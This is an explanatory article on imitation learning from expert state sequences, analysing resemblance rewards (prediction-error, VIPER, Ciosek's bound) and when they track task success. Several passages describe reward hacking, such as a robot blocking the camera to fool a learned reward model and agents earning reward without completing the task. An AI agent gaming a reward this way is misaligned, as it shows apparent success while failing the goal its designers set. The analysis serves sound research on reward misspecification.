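# Rewarding resemblance to expert state sequences: when it tracks task success and when it rewards familiarity

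## Background: learning from demonstrated states, and rewards that stand in for a goal

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Many recordings show only the situations the expert passed through, as video frames or sensor readings, and not the commands that produced them. One way to learn from these is to reward the agent whenever its situation resembles the expert's and let it improve by trial and error. This is convenient because nobody has to define the task. But the reward then measures resemblance to the recordings rather than success at the task, so an agent can learn to resemble the expert closely without doing the task.

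### A robot arm and a door

Suppose a robot arm has to close a cupboard door. The state consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and of the door, and what happens next depends only on the state and on what the arm does now. Often the arm has no direct access to the state and works from an observation, such as a camera image, which shows where the door is but not how fast it is moving. An action is a command, here a torque for each motor. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it may involve chance. The environment is everything the policy does not control, including the hinges and the physics of the arm itself, and it turns a state and an action into the next state.

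One attempt at the door is an episode, and the full record of its states and actions is a trajectory. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the door latches and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, latching at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61 and latching at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the arm gets a higher return by latching the door sooner. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, stress that no teacher supplies the right action during this search. The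 agent receives only rewards, which may come long after the actions that led to them. They also distinguish a state's reward from its value, which is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Gripping the handle gives no reward in this example, but its value is high for an arm that usually goes on to push.

The expected return can also be written as a sum over all state-action pairs, as in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), and this form makes many later arguments easier. Each pair contributes its reward multiplied by the number of times the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less if there is discounting. Dividing the visit counts by their total gives the policy's occupancy, the share of its time it spends on each pair. If a reward depends only on the current state, two policies with the same occupancy of states earn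 the same expected return, even if they visit those states in different orders.

The latch reward accurately reflects success but is hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves almost at random and hardly ever latches the door, so its reward is nearly always zero. The designer can add a small reward for bringing the hand near the handle, but the arm may then learn to collect that reward without latching the door. Gammelli and colleagues give this as one motive for imitation learning, since reward functions are hard to design and optimisation can exploit them in undesirable ways, while demonstrating the task is sometimes easy.

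### Demonstrations without actions

Traditional imitation learning assumes that a demonstration contains both states and actions. For a robot, these could be joint angles and torque commands, respectively (*Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, 2019). A video of a person closing a cupboard contains no torques. Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues (2018), in *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping*, compare this to a handwriting lesson in which the teacher shows the letters but does not tell the pupil how much force to apply with each finger. The gap persists in current robotics, where human video supplies frames and timestamps and developers usually have to infer the actions, according to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI*.

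Learning from demonstrations without recorded actions is attractive because it makes more material usable. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) cites internet video and demonstrations by experts whose bodies differ from the learner's.

Logs from other robots often include commands, but these may be useless to the learner. A torque that eases the door shut on one arm may slam it on a stronger one. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, note that even two robots of the same make can respond differently because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. But the effect on the world, here a door angle that shrinks to zero, can carry over. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, define the aim as having the learner's actions produce the same effect on the environment as the expert's,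 even if the actions differ.

Researchers call this problem imitation from observation, or learning from observation. The learner works from an expert state sequence, which is the series of states or video frames recorded while an expert did a task. The expert's actions are not recorded. These sequences may need translating before they can be compared with the learner's own, because a camera across the room and a camera on the robot's wrist produce very different pictures of the same closing door.

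### Log-likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

Methods of this kind compare an agent's behaviour with a model's predictions, mainly using three quantities from probability theory. A coin toss is enough to define them. Suppose a model assigns heads a probability of 90 per cent.

The log-likelihood of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it: with natural logarithms, −0.11 for heads and −2.30 for tails. It is high when the model expected what happened. The log-likelihoods of successive tosses add up, just as rewards do over an episode. (For continuous quantities such as joint angles a probability density replaces the probability, and its logarithm can be positive.)

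Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average negative log-likelihood of outcomes drawn from that distribution. A fair coin has entropy 0.69, the highest possible for a coin. The 90 per cent coin has entropy 0.33, and a coin with two heads has entropy 0.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of an outcome's log-likelihood under the first distribution minus its log-likelihood under the second, with outcomes drawn from the first. If a coin is fair but a model gives heads a 90 per cent probability, the divergence from the coin to the model is 0.51. The divergence from the model to the coin is 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

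### Four ways to use an expert

The most direct approach, behaviour cloning, copies the expert's actions. The designer fits a policy that gives the expert's recorded actions high log-likelihood in the expert's recorded states, without a reward or trial and error. The known weakness is drift. A small mistake puts the arm in a position the expert never occupied, where the policy has no example to copy, and the next mistake is likely to be larger. When the recordings lack actions, the learner can first use its own experience to build an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to the next. It then uses the model to fill in the expert's missing actions and clones those.

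Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert was pursuing a goal. It looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the appeal with driving across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, whereas a learner that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can find its way through streets the expert never drove. However, demonstrations do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Less trivially, recordings of a door being closed are about equally consistent with a reward for the door being shut, for the hand having followed the handle to the frame, or for the arm having reached its final posture. These methods need a further principle to choose between rewards, such as preferring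 the reward that separates the expert most clearly from other policies, or the explanation that leaves behaviour as random as the evidence allows.

A discriminator can provide a reward without anyone having to infer the expert's goal. It is a classifier trained to tell the expert's samples from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for samples it classifies as the expert's. Torabi and colleagues train the discriminator on state transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states, because the demonstrations don't include actions and because two agents can visit the same states in opposite orders. They repeatedly run the current policy, collect its transitions, update the discriminator on these and the expert's, and improve the policy against the updated discriminator.

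A short calculation gives the reward that an ideal discriminator would produce. Suppose that a given state change takes up a share $e$ of the expert's time and a share $a$ of the agent's. Let $c$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to "expert". Training pushes $c$ towards the value that maximises

$$e \log c + a \log(1-c).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $c = e/(e+a)$. Burnwal and colleagues take the reward to be $\log c - \log(1-c)$, which at this value of $c$ equals $\log(e/a)$. If the expert spends 30 per cent of its time on some state change, an agent that spends 10 per cent there gets a reward of log 3, about 1.10, for each visit. At 30 per cent the reward is zero, and at 60 per cent it is −0.69. Averaged over everything the agent does, this reward is the negative KL divergence from the agent's occupancy to the expert's, so maximising it means matching the expert's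 proportions. All this assumes a perfect discriminator, but in practice designers alternate between training the discriminator and the policy, and never train the discriminator to completion.

The remaining approach is to train a model on the expert's states alone, then freeze it and use it to score the agent. Kimura and colleagues aim to "reward known good states and penalize unknown deviations". Their model predicts the next state from earlier ones, and the agent loses more reward the further the state it reaches is from the prediction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) also score the agent this way, using a video model. They first map the agent's frames into the expert's visual domain, to allow for a different colour or body shape, then use the likelihood of the result under the model as the reward.

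Discriminators and expert-only models both produce what can be called a resemblance reward, meaning any reward that grows as the agent's states or state changes look more like the expert's. An ideal discriminator gives less reward for a state change the more often the agent repeats it, whereas a fixed expert model gives the same reward whenever the same history is followed by the same next state, however often that happens.

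### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The true reward would express everything the designer wants. A designer who wants an agent to close a cupboard, for example, also wants the hinges intact and would prefer the paint unscratched. Hardly anyone can write all of that down, so training uses a proxy reward, which the agent optimises in place of the true one. Reward misspecification is the mismatch between these two reward functions. It may do no harm if the agent never reaches situations where the two differ.

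Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises the proxy reward in ways that fail to raise, or that lower, the true reward. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot, reported by other researchers in 2017, that was supposed to grasp an object. It placed itself between the object and the camera, which made a learned reward model register success. Such behaviour doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training favours whatever scores well.

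Papers define reward hacking in different ways. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment where a model has to solve arithmetic puzzles, counts a single attempt as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. That works when success is all or nothing and easy to check. Skalse and colleagues instead call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders. This is strict, since training might never produce those two policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares an agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic problem, and counts the agent as hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy. For a robot arm learning to close a door, it is usually enough to define hacking as the score going up without the door closing more often.

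### What the expert's success implies

A resemblance reward is a proxy. It measures whether the states the agent reaches resemble the expert's, while the designer wants the agent to complete a task, such as closing a door.

We might expect resemblance to the expert to track task success because the recordings show an expert doing the task. Kimura and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert chose actions that would maximise its future reward, so an agent that makes the expert's state changes likely should collect more of that reward too. This is hard to dispute for an agent that reproduces the whole demonstration. But the recordings establish only that an expert who was closing the door passed through these states, and the reward depends on the converse being true, that an agent in similar states is closing the door. An arm can earn reward for holding its hand at the handle in a recorded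 posture without ever pushing, or for bringing the door to within a millimetre of the frame, where the camera image is almost identical to that of a latched door. It can also lose reward for knocking the door shut with its elbow, because no recording shows that.

Familiarity here means how well a situation fits the demonstrations, or the model trained on them, whether or not the task is getting done. Task success means that the arm met the goal the demonstrations were meant to show, and it must be judged by something that does not depend on resemblance, such as a sensor on the latch. Evaluating any resemblance reward requires knowing when an agent that maximises familiarity also achieves task success, and what the agent does when those conditions fail.

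## How prediction error becomes a reward

In 2018, Kimura and colleagues proposed a reward that falls as the agent's next state gets further from a model's prediction of the expert's next state. They tested it on simulated movement tasks and video games. In 2023, a method called VIPER did something similar with a video model, but used a log-likelihood instead of the distance from the prediction.

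### From a forecast to a reward

The method has two stages, and the agent plays no part in the first. The designer trains a predictor, with parameters $\theta$, to give a high log-likelihood to the state that came next in the recording:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{episodes}}\;\sum_{t}\;\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

The sums run over every step of every expert episode, and $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. Kimura and colleagues assume that $p_\theta$ is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the forecast, written $\theta(s_t)$, so training minimizes the squared distance between the forecast and the recorded next state. The notation shows only the current state, but earlier states can also affect the forecast in the three experiments below, because the predictor is an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step.

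In the second stage the predictor stays fixed. The agent observes $s_t$, takes an action, arrives in $s_{t+1}$ and receives the reward

$$r_t = -\psi\big(\lVert s_{t+1}-\theta(s_t)\rVert\big).$$

The double bars stand for distance and $\psi$ is a function that reshapes it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy as if this reward came from the environment. The action does not appear in the formula, so the agent can use any torques that take it to the right state. The agent also receives a reward at every step, even in tasks where a hand-written reward would be zero until the end.

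In the cupboard door example, suppose the state is just the door's angle and the expert in the recordings closes the door by two degrees per step. When the door is at 40 degrees, the forecast is 38. If $\psi$ leaves the distance as it is, an agent that brings the door to 38 gets 0, one that gets it only to 39 gets −1, and one that pulls it open to 42 gets −4. The next forecast starts from wherever the agent is, so the agent at 39 degrees is compared with 37 at the following step, not with the 36 that the expert would have reached by then. The reward therefore depends on how closely each move matches what the expert usually does from that state, and having fallen behind the expert earlier doesn't lower it.

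### The shape of ψ

Kimura and colleagues tried three shapes. With a linear $\psi$, every extra unit of distance costs the same. The hyperbolic tangent levels off. For the robot arm they used $-10\tanh(d)$, where $d$ is the distance, which gives about −1.0 at a distance of 0.1, −7.6 at a distance of 1 and −9.95 at a distance of 3. Past that point the agent gains almost nothing by getting somewhat closer. The shape they call Gaussian gives

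$$r_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s_{t+1}-\theta(s_t)\rVert}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0. Unlike the other two it is always positive. The number $\sigma$ sets how much error the reward tolerates, and here the printed formula is a little puzzling, because a Gaussian would have the distance squared. With $\sigma = 0.005$, one of the values they used, the reward as printed halves at a distance of 0.000035. With the distance squared it halves at about 0.006, which seems more usable, so the square may simply be missing from the paper.

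All three shapes give the highest reward to the same next state, the forecast itself, but they can rank whole episodes differently. Suppose two episodes each last ten steps, with no discounting. In the first, nine steps match the forecast exactly and the tenth misses by 30. In the second, every step misses by 1. The plain distance gives returns of −30 and −10, so the second episode is better, but $-10\tanh(d)$ gives about −10 and −76, so the first is better. An agent trained on the plain distance may therefore learn to make small errors at every step, while an agent trained on the tanh shape may learn to match the forecast exactly except for an occasional large miss. The demonstrations don't determine which of these the designer should prefer.

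### Scoring a state and scoring a step

Kimura and colleagues use a simpler method as a baseline. They train a generative model on single expert states, so that it learns to reconstruct the kinds of state the expert visited. The agent's reward depends on how closely the model can reconstruct the state the agent has reached. This keeps the agent near demonstrated states but ignores their order.

The door shows why order matters. The angles 42, 40 and 38 all occur in the recordings, so the single-state reward is as high for an agent opening the door as for one closing it. The next-state reward tells the two apart, because from 40 degrees the forecast is 38 and never 42. (The difference shrinks if the state includes the door's speed, since then a single state already shows which way the door is moving. A single camera image doesn't.)

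Why should a reward for making the expert's moves also lead to the expert's goal? Kimura and colleagues start from a formal problem, which is to find the reward function with the highest expected value over state changes:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}\, r(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

Choosing $r$ to maximize expected reward has no solution, because adding 1 to any reward function increases the expected reward. It does have a solution if $r$ must be the logarithm of a probability distribution $q$ and the state changes are the expert's. Under the expert's distribution $p$, the expected value of $\log q$ is lower than that of $\log p$ by the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, which is zero only when $q = p$. The best reward is therefore the log-probability of the next state under $p$, which the predictor learns to estimate.

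So far this only describes what the expert does next. Linking it to the goal requires assuming, as mentioned earlier, that the expert was maximising its own future reward. That assumption is a good reason to copy the expert's moves, but it provides very little basis for judging departures from them. Two moves that miss the forecast by one centimetre, one to the left and one to the right, get the same reward even if there is an obstacle on the left.

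### The robot arm

In the first experiment, Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm moves in a plane and has to bring its tip to a target. The state contains the position of the elbow, the angle of the second joint, the speeds of both joints and the position of the target. A trained agent supplied 2,000 demonstration episodes. The learner used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. The links are 0.1 and 0.11 long, while each coordinate of the target is drawn from −0.27 to 0.27, so a little over half of the targets are out of reach and the arm can at best stretch towards them.

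Kimura and colleagues compared their reward with two hand-written rewards based on the distance from tip to target, with the single-state reward, and with a predictor given the expert's actions as well as its states. They also ran behaviour cloning. They included a small penalty for large actions in all the rewards, which they say the arm needed to find the shortest path, so the agent did not learn from resemblance alone.

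The next-state reward beat every baseline except the dense hand-written reward, which it nearly matched. The single-state reward failed. The predictor that also took actions as input did poorly, whereas behaviour cloning did relatively well. Kimura and colleagues conclude that when demonstrations include actions, copying them is better than predicting a reward.

The paper does not explain why the action-aware predictor fails, but one possible reason is that a predictor given both the state and the action mostly has to model physics. It may forecast the result of a bad action just as accurately as the result of a good one, and then a small error means only that the arm moved in a physically predictable way. A predictor without the action must also forecast the expert's choice, so its error grows when the agent chooses differently. If this explanation is right, the reward works partly because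 the predictor doesn't see the actions.

Two of the other comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first, the single-state reward was $-\tanh(d)$ and the next-state reward was $-10\tanh(d)$, with the same action cost added to both. That cost could reach 1.41 per step, more than the range of the single-state reward, so an arm trained on it may have done best by hardly moving. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of ignoring the order of states from the effect of the smaller weight. The second comparison is with a hand-written reward that the paper calls sparse, which is $-100\tanh$ of the distance to the target. This reward is nearly proportional to distance over the distances possible in this environment, so it gives the arm feedback everywhere. Beating it does not show that the predictor can make up for a reward that is usually zero.

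### The obstacle and the bird

In the second experiment, a point has to move to a target without hitting an obstacle. The point, target and obstacle all start in random places. People guided the 800 demonstrations, which contain only states, so behaviour cloning could not use them directly. The hand-written reward used for comparison was the distance to the obstacle minus the distance to the target.

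Kimura and colleagues tested two versions of their own reward, both with the Gaussian shape. One compared the whole next state with its forecast, and the other compared only the point's position. Agents learned to reach the target faster with the predictor's reward than with the hand-written one, and the position-only version did best.

But the hand-written reward is a weak baseline. It equals the distance from the obstacle minus the distance to the target. If the obstacle is at 0 and the target at 3 on a line, the reward at the target is 3 − 0 = 3, and the reward at position 10, past the target, is also 10 − 7 = 3. By the triangle inequality, no position can earn more than the distance between obstacle and target, but the agent earns that maximum anywhere on the ray that runs from the target directly away from the obstacle. The reward therefore doesn't single out success, since an agent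 could move past the target and still earn the maximum.

The advantage of the position-only version makes sense given what the state contains: the point's position and velocity, the positions of the target and obstacle, and the point's position relative to each. The target and obstacle do not move during an episode, so any error in predicting their positions is noise that the agent cannot reduce. However, $\sigma$ also changed between the two versions, from 0.005 to 0.002, and some of the improvement may come from that.

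The third experiment uses the video game Flappy Bird, in which the player makes a bird flap to steer it through gaps between pipes. The agent received four consecutive greyscale images and learned with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available command and picks the command with the highest estimate. A trained agent provided only 10 demonstration episodes. The predictor forecast the bird's next position from the images, and the reward compared this forecast with the true position from the simulator. The hand-written reward was 0.1 for each step survived, 1 for passing a pipe and −1 for hitting one.

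The agent learned faster with the predictor's reward than with the hand-written one. Kimura and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the points for passing a pipe arrive well after the flap that earned them, while the predictor's reward scores every movement immediately. The predictor's reward also did significantly better than behaviour cloning, which they attribute to the small number of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning was a good option in the Reacher experiment, which had 2,000 demonstration episodes, but here there were only 10.

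Flappy Bird is also a favourable case because staying alive is nearly the whole task, and the Gaussian-shaped reward encourages that. The reward is positive at every step and stops when the bird crashes, so surviving longer adds reward regardless of how good the forecasts are.

### A different reward for each task

The three experiments share a recipe, but they do not share a reward function.

| Task | Demonstrations | What the predictor forecasts | Reward for distance $d$ |
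|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2,000 episodes from a trained agent | whole next state | $-10\tanh(d)$, plus an action cost |
| Mover with obstacle | 800 human-guided episodes | whole next state | $\exp(-d/2\sigma^2)$, $\sigma = 0.005$ |
| Mover with obstacle | the same 800 | position only | $\exp(-d/2\sigma^2)$, $\sigma = 0.002$ |
| Flappy Bird | 10 episodes from a trained agent | the bird's position | $\exp(-d/2\sigma^2)$, $\sigma = 0.02$ |

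A fourth experiment, on Super Mario Bros., needed a linear reward with a cut-off, because without it Mario could collect reward by standing at the start. Kimura and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that none of their rewards could work in every environment without changes to its definition.

This need for tuning matters more than usual because the method's attraction is that nobody has to write down the task. The designer still has to choose the shape, the tolerance and the parts of the state to compare, and the obvious way to choose is to train several agents and see which of them reaches the target. That requires a measure of task success, which the resemblance reward was meant to replace. The designer may need this measure only a few times and not at every step, which is a real saving, but the method still depends on knowledge of the task.

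### Squared error as a log-likelihood

The predictor learns by maximising a log-likelihood, while the agent's reward is based on a distance. For a Gaussian these are closely related. Suppose the state has $k$ components and the model spreads its probability around the forecast with the same fixed width $\sigma$ in every direction. Then

$$\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) = -\frac{\lVert s_{t+1}-\theta(s_t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

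The second term is constant, so maximising the log-likelihood is the same as minimising squared error. With one component and $\sigma = 1$, for example, the log-likelihood is −0.92 for a perfect forecast, −1.42 for an error of 1 and −2.92 for an error of 2, so it falls by half the squared error. The equivalence also holds when the agent does the maximising, provided that episodes have a fixed length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return.

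The reward shapes in the experiments are related to this formula but not identical to it. A linear penalty on the unsquared distance is the log-likelihood of a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Gaussian shape, which squares the distance, is proportional to the likelihood rather than its logarithm. Without the logarithm, the agent can lose at most 1 on a bad step, whereas with it the loss has no limit.

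A more serious limitation of a fixed-width Gaussian is that it has only one peak. Suppose that half of the experts pass an obstacle by stepping one centimetre to the left and half by stepping one centimetre to the right, and that the earlier states don't show which way they will go. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, which is straight ahead. An agent that walks into the obstacle, as no expert did, then has an error of 0 and gets the highest reward, while an agent that steps to either side has an error of 1.

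A model that assigns probabilities to separate outcomes avoids this problem. If it gives 49.5 per cent to each side and 1 per cent to the middle, the log-likelihood is −0.70 for going round either side and −4.61 for going straight on. The designer still trains a model on expert sequences, freezes it and scores the agent's next state, but can now use any model that yields a probability.

### VIPER

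*Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) took an intermediate step with a method called FORM, which trains one generative model on the expert's sequences and another on the agent's own. Burnwal and colleagues describe the reward as the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. FORM used low-dimensional readings of the body's internal state rather than images.

VIPER, short for Video Prediction Rewards, uses only the expert's model and works from video. Escontrela and colleagues presented it in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first train a video model on recordings of experts. It has two parts, a compressor and a predictor. The compressor turns each frame into a grid of codes from a fixed list, a bit like describing a picture with a limited set of tiles. The predictor is an autoregressive transformer, the type of network behind most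 language models, and it gives a probability to each code in turn on the basis of the codes before it. The agent then acts, and the frozen model scores each new frame $x_{t+1}$ given the frames so far:

$$r_t = \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The complete reward also has a term that encourages exploration.

Because the codes come one after another, the log-likelihood of a frame is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its codes. Suppose a frame has 64 codes and the model gives each a probability of 90 per cent. The reward is 64 × −0.105, or about −6.7. If one code instead had a probability of 0.1 per cent, the reward would be about −13.5, so a single surprising patch of the image can lower the reward as much as all the other patches together. Rewards also add up across frames, so without discounting the return is the log-likelihood of everything after the first frame.

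Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (moving simulated bodies), RLBench (handling objects with a simulated robot arm) and Atari video games. They report expert-level control across a wide range of these tasks without a programmed task reward. They also obtained usable rewards for a tabletop robot in a setting where they had no expert recordings, because the video model generalised from other robot bodies.

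This is much stronger evidence that a resemblance reward can lead to task success than the 2018 experiments gave. It covers many more tasks, and it uses the same kind of score for running, arcade games and manipulation, whereas Kimura and colleagues had to redesign theirs for each task. Agents trained to maximize the likelihood, with some help from the exploration term, often ended up performing well, but this doesn't show that the likelihood itself tracks success at every point in training.

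### Where later work places them

In 2019, *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* discussed Kimura and colleagues' method as an example of reward engineering, in which a person designs a reward function from the demonstrations and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise it. It stressed that such a reward is an estimate and may differ from the one the demonstrator was pursuing. In 2025, Burnwal and colleagues kept the category but used FORM as their example of next-state prediction. They find these methods easy to formalise, but warn that performance depends on the choice of reward, much as the 2018 experiments had suggested.

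Surveys usually group VIPER with video models. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024) has a category for video predictors used as reward functions, which it considers among the most promising ways to get rewards from video, along with models that connect video to language. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists VIPER under reward prediction next to Diffusion Reward, which scores the agent by how uncertain a video model is about the next frame rather than by how likely the frame was.

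By 2026 VIPER had also become a standard baseline, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards alone and found that VIPER performed reasonably well when they changed the colours in Control Suite tasks, although it has no mechanism for handling colour changes. Their own likelihood-based method did better on most tasks, while two discriminator-based methods did badly and learned erratically.

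VIPER's reward did worse on manipulation tasks. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on 12 tasks from the MetaWorld suite and 4 from ManiSkill. Every agent received the task's own sparse reward and an exploration bonus, and some also received a learned reward. Without a learned reward, agents finished with an average success rate of 56.8 per cent on MetaWorld and 74.6 per cent on ManiSkill. Adding VIPER's reward lowered these rates to 39.9 and 40.9 per cent. The comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, and 16 tasks is not many, but on these tasks the resemblance reward seems to have made agents succeed less often than they would have without it.

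Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A likelihood computed from whole images depends on lighting, camera position and background as well as the task, and a high likelihood at one moment does not show that the agent is making progress. Their alternative is closer to the 2018 method than to VIPER. It forecasts the next moments in a learned representation meant to keep only what matters for the task, takes the squared error $e$ between the forecast and what happened, and converts it to $\exp(-e)$, which is the Gaussian shape again. The agent's reward is the change in this number since a short time earlier, not the number itself. Agents trained with this reward reached 94.3 per cent on MetaWorld and 87.5 per cent on ManiSkill.

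## When rewarding familiar situations is enough to succeed

If an agent makes each state change as often as the expert does, it gets the same true reward as the expert, provided that reward depends only on state changes. Training on a resemblance reward will at best bring an agent close to this match. We therefore need to know how much a small mismatch can reduce success, and when a high resemblance reward implies that the mismatch is small.

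### What a small mismatch can cost

Let $d_E(x)$ be the share of its steps that the expert spends on state change $x$, and $d_A(x)$ the agent's share. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the share of time they give to any set of state changes. It equals half the sum of all the individual differences:

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |d_E(x)-d_A(x)|$$

If the expert spends 90 per cent of its steps moving the door and 10 per cent holding it shut, and the agent spends 80 and 20 per cent, the distance is 0.1.

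Now suppose that the true reward $R(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The expert's average reward per step exceeds the agent's by

$$\sum_x \big(d_E(x)-d_A(x)\big)R(x).$$

Where the agent's share is larger, the term is zero or negative. Where the expert's share is larger, the term is at most $d_E(x)-d_A(x)$, because $R$ is at most 1, and these differences add up to $e$. So the expert's average reward is at most $e$ higher than the agent's. The same argument with the expert and agent swapped shows that it is at most $e$ lower.

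Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, proves a looser version of this bound, with $2e$ in place of $e$, and a converse. If an agent's average reward is within $e$ of the expert's for every reward function between 0 and 1, then its occupancy is within $e$ of the expert's. Matching the expert's occupancy therefore keeps the agent's average reward close to the expert's whichever of these functions is the true reward, including one that nobody has thought of.

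The bound is weak because it concerns average reward per step. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the true reward is 1 at the step when the door latches and 0 otherwise. An expert that always latches the door averages 0.001 per step. An agent that copies every step except that one has a mismatch of only 0.001 but never succeeds. If success can happen only once in an episode of $T$ steps, a mismatch of $e$ allows two success rates to differ by as much as $Te$. With 1,000 steps and an expert that never fails, guaranteeing 90 per cent success therefore requires a mismatch of 0.0001 or less.

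A small mismatch matters less if success lasts. If the reward is 1 for every step on which the door is shut, and the expert has it shut for the last 900 of 1,000 steps, the expert's average reward is 0.9. A mismatch of 0.001 can then lower the agent's average by only about a thousandth of that.

### Ciosek's theorem

Ciosek shows when rewarding familiarity produces a small mismatch. The agent receives a reward of 1 when its state and action occur together in the expert's recording, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises this reward. The method needs recorded actions, which expert state sequences lack.

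The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. The expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. Both the expert and the trained agent must be able to eventually reach any state from any other, and their returns to a state must not be limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. A door that stays shut forever breaks the first of these two conditions, so we have to assume that someone reopens it and the task restarts.

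Let $|S|$ be the number of states and $\tau$ the expert's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which it no longer matters where the expert started. If the recording contains at least

$$N = \max\{800\,|S|,\; 450\log(2/\delta)\}\,\frac{\tau^3}{\eta^2}$$

steps, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent's occupancy of state-action pairs is within $\eta$ of the expert's, and its average true reward is at most $\eta$ lower.

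The proof starts with the expert's own score. The expert would miss the reward only on state-action pairs that are not in the recording, and if the recording is long, the expert spends only a small share $\kappa$ of its steps on such pairs. An agent that maximises the reward scores at least as well as the expert, so it misses the reward on at most a share $\kappa$ of its steps.

On every rewarded step the agent has taken the expert's action, because a deterministic expert has only one action per state. A run of rewarded steps therefore follows the expert's policy exactly. Even if the run begins in an unusual state, the expert's policy soon leads back to the expert's usual mix of states, and the total reward lost on the way is at most $4\tau$, however long the run lasts. Each unrewarded step therefore adds a loss of at most 1 on the step itself and at most $4\tau$ in the run that follows.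 Over a long trajectory, the average loss per step is at most $\kappa(1+4\tau)$, which is 0.081 when $\kappa = 0.001$ and $\tau = 20$.

With 1,000 states, a mixing time of 10 and a tolerance $\eta$ of 0.1, the formula requires 80 billion recorded steps. If success takes up one step in 1,000, the tolerance has to be below 0.001, which multiplies the requirement by more than 10,000. Ciosek warns that the bound can be very loose when the expert mixes slowly. The theorem is more useful for explaining why such a reward can work than for guaranteeing that it will work for a particular robot.

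Ciosek's experiments are more encouraging. An agent in a continuous problem almost never repeats a recorded pair exactly, so Ciosek replaced the all-or-nothing reward with 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair. The theorem does not cover this new reward. Agents trained with it learned well from 16 expert episodes on four simulated walking and running tasks. Several competing methods also learned well, but behaviour cloning did not. On Hopper, one of the four tasks, Ciosek found a nearly linear relationship between the resemblance return and the true return during the first 50,000 training steps. This is direct evidence that the resemblance return can track task success, but it covers only early training on a task where every step contributes to success.

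The assumption of a deterministic expert is essential. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so no fixed reward can force an agent to reproduce a random expert's proportions. Suppose the expert, with its hand on the handle, pushes 95 per cent of the time and waits 5 per cent of the time. Both actions are in the recording, so an agent that waits forever gets the full reward. (A corridor in the next section shows the same problem with a likelihood reward.)

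### States, actions and state changes

Ciosek's argument requires a reward that singles out one action in each state. A reward based only on whether a state is familiar doesn't do that, so the agent can keep collecting reward while holding the door at any angle that appears in the recordings.

Rewarding state changes that resemble the expert's doesn't require recorded actions. If the expert never paused, it also keeps the agent from earning reward by staying in one familiar state. For example, if the door always moves from 40 degrees to 38 in the recordings, holding it at 40 earns nothing.

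If every familiar state has exactly one familiar successor, rewarding resemblance to the expert's state sequences works as well as having the expert's actions. An agent that starts where the expert started and earns the full reward at each step must move to the expert's second state, then its third, and so on until the door is shut. It may use different torques than the expert, but they don't affect the true reward if that reward depends only on state changes. A deterministic expert in a deterministic environment meets the one-successor condition.

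Rewarding familiar state changes can fail when the environment is random. Suppose the door's hinge sticks on one push in ten, so the expert sometimes pushes at 40 degrees and the door doesn't move. Staying at 40 degrees then becomes familiar, and an agent there gets the full reward without pushing. If the recordings included actions, pushing would be the only familiar action at 40 degrees, so the agent would have to keep pushing to get the reward.

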